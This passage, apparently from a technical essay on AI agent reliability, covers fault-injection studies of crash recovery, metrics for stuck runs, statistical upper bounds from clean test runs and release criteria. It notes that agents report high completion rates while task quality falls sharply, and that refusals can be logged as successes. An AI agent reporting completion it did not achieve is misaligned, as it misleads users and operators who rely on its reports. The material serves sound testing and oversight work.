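*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested an agent system with several of the protections described earlier. The full design checks permission, records each action before sending it, and uses an idempotency key. After a crash, it queries the outside service to find out what happened. It marks an action as complete only with a sealed record of the evidence.

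Xu injected ten types of fault and compared the full design with three simpler designs and three versions that each lacked some protections. Every design replayed the same 96 recorded model replies, so differences in the model's behaviour couldn't affect the comparison. A separate log at the simulated outside service recorded what had really happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two computers, and the counts below were the same on both.

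| Design | Repeated actions after a crash or replay | Outcome unclear after a crash that followed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler designs | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full design without the check after a crash | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full design | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

Without the check, the system repeated no actions, but it never determined whether an interrupted action had succeeded. A team that counted only repeated actions would have missed this failure.

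The full design got stuck in another way when Xu injected errors into the writing of the evidence, leaving 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The actions had already taken place, but the system couldn't mark them as complete without the evidence. This resembles the freeze that needed a report. The full design also handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Xu built both the designs and the outside service and ran each trial on a single machine, so real services may behave differently.

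### What to measure

Five measures show whether a product recovers and what the recovery costs.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Stuck share | Runs that a named party can't return to normal service within the time limit, as a share of all runs started |
| Time to recover | Time from the last confirmed useful step before the failure to the next correct one |
| Party needed | The first party that can restore service, in the order agent, user, operator, supplier, or nobody |
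| Duplicate effects | Extra payments, messages or other actions, counted in the outside service's records |
| Unsafe actions during recovery | Actions that a working safeguard would have blocked, from the failure until normal service returns |

The last measure matters because a repair can do more damage than the fault. Jarmak cites research on cloud incidents in which the recovery action caused the severe failure.

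Test results need to include runs that never finish. *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, the study of agents whose tools failed silently, excluded 84 of its 480 initial runs from its percentages, and 66 of those 84 had reached a limit on repeated steps. That was reasonable for a study of what agents tell users, but a product team that did the same would remove many of its stuck runs. An average recovery time that leaves out runs that never recovered will also be misleadingly short.

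Agents can have high completion rates even when they do tasks poorly. Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks on two open-weight models and three agent frameworks, for 1,350 runs. Agents completed 95–100% of runs without injected faults and 88–97% with them, depending on the model and framework. But with faults, their average score for completing the task correctly fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The faults were mostly permanent, so this was a severe test. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

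A completion rate can also favour a worse design. In 25 of Xu's trials, the full design performed the action exactly once but didn't mark it as complete, while the simplest design was counted as successful in the matching trials.

Error rates mislead too, since refusals can return a success code. Suppose that of 1,000 runs, 10 return errors, 60 are refusals with a success code, and 15 others leave a payment unresolved without reporting an error. The dashboard shows a 1% error rate, but 8.5% of runs failed.

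### What 300 clean runs can show

Passing all 192 tests doesn't tell a team how often real users will get stuck, because the team chose the cases. To estimate that, it needs a random sample of ordinary work. If each run has a probability *p* of getting stuck and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no stuck runs in 300 is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If each run independently has probability *p* of getting stuck, the chance of seeing no stuck runs in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%. For *n* trials with no stuck runs, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation to doctors for complications they hadn't yet seen. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating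 AI systems, bounding the rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials with no failures.

For a product with 50,000 runs a day, a bound of 1% still allows up to 500 stuck runs daily. If the true rate were 0.5%, or 250 a day, a test of 300 runs would find no stuck runs 22% of the time. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a case in which an outcome with a known probability of 1 in 70 never appeared in 256 random trials.

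Fault injection can give a tighter bound for a specific failure. Suppose 2% of real runs lose a reply, and none of 300 independent runs with an injected lost reply gets stuck. Then at most about 1% of runs that lose a reply get stuck, which is 0.02% of all runs, or 10 a day. This bound holds only if the injected failure resembles the real one and the 2% figure is accurate. To bound the total, the team also has to add the results for all the other failures.

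Several things can make the runs less independent or less representative than they appear.

- The team repeats the same few tasks. If the software always responds to a fault in the same way, 300 repeats tell the team no more than one.
- Runs share a cache, a queue or an account, so one run affects the next.
- Real failures come together in an outage, while the test injects them one at a time.
- The test tasks are shorter or simpler than real work.
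- A tester helps runs that are about to fail. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes a similar point about actions that a person approved, where a clean record is partly evidence about the reviewer.

Repeated tasks are the easiest of these to correct for. If each task runs *m* times and the results for a task have correlation ρ, then *n* runs provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

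independent ones. Suppose the 300 runs are ten repeats of 30 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 55 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.3%. If all ten repeats always agree, there are effectively 30 runs and the bound is 9.5%.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) found no events in 141 trials, which gives an upper bound of 2.65% on the event rate if the trials are independent. Because the trials came from only nine configurations, the paper corrected its bound for correlation between them, raising it to between 8.8% and 41.7%, depending on the correlation assumed.

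### Release criteria and signals to watch

A reviewer could approve a release if it meets all of these criteria.

1. After every possible case in the plan, and every follow-up case from the state map, the system returns to an acceptable state. If it needs a person's help, that person is on duty and can act within the time limit.
2. Tests have used every exit on the map at least once, and every off switch on each type of thing it can turn off.
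3. No test caused a duplicate payment, message or deletion, or an unsafe action during recovery. A single one stops the release, however good the averages are.
4. The deliberately unprotected version failed its tests.
5. At least 95% of recoveries finished before the task's deadline. When several failures hit the same run, later recoveries took no longer than the first.
6. The upper bound on the stuck share, multiplied by the expected number of runs a day, is no more than staff can rescue in a day.

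The last criterion determines how many runs the team must sample. If staff can rescue 20 sessions a day and the product has 2,000 runs a day, a bound of 1% is enough. With 50,000 runs a day, the bound has to be 0.04%, which takes about 7,500 clean independent runs to establish.

Few teams will manage that many before release, so the product should go first to a small share of users. Changes to settings and off switches should roll out just as gradually, which would have limited Cloudflare's outage. During and after the rollout, these signals can reveal stuck states that the tests missed.

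- The age of the oldest open approval request, and of the oldest action with an unknown outcome. Averages can hide a few that have waited for days.
- The number of sessions that get the same refusal or error three times in a row.
- The number of users who start a new session within minutes of a refusal. They may have lost their work without reporting it.
- The time that tasks spend at a reduced level of service.
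- Duplicate actions in the records of outside services.
- The number of cases that staff free by hand, with the cause of each. The team should reproduce each new cause as a test before the next release.
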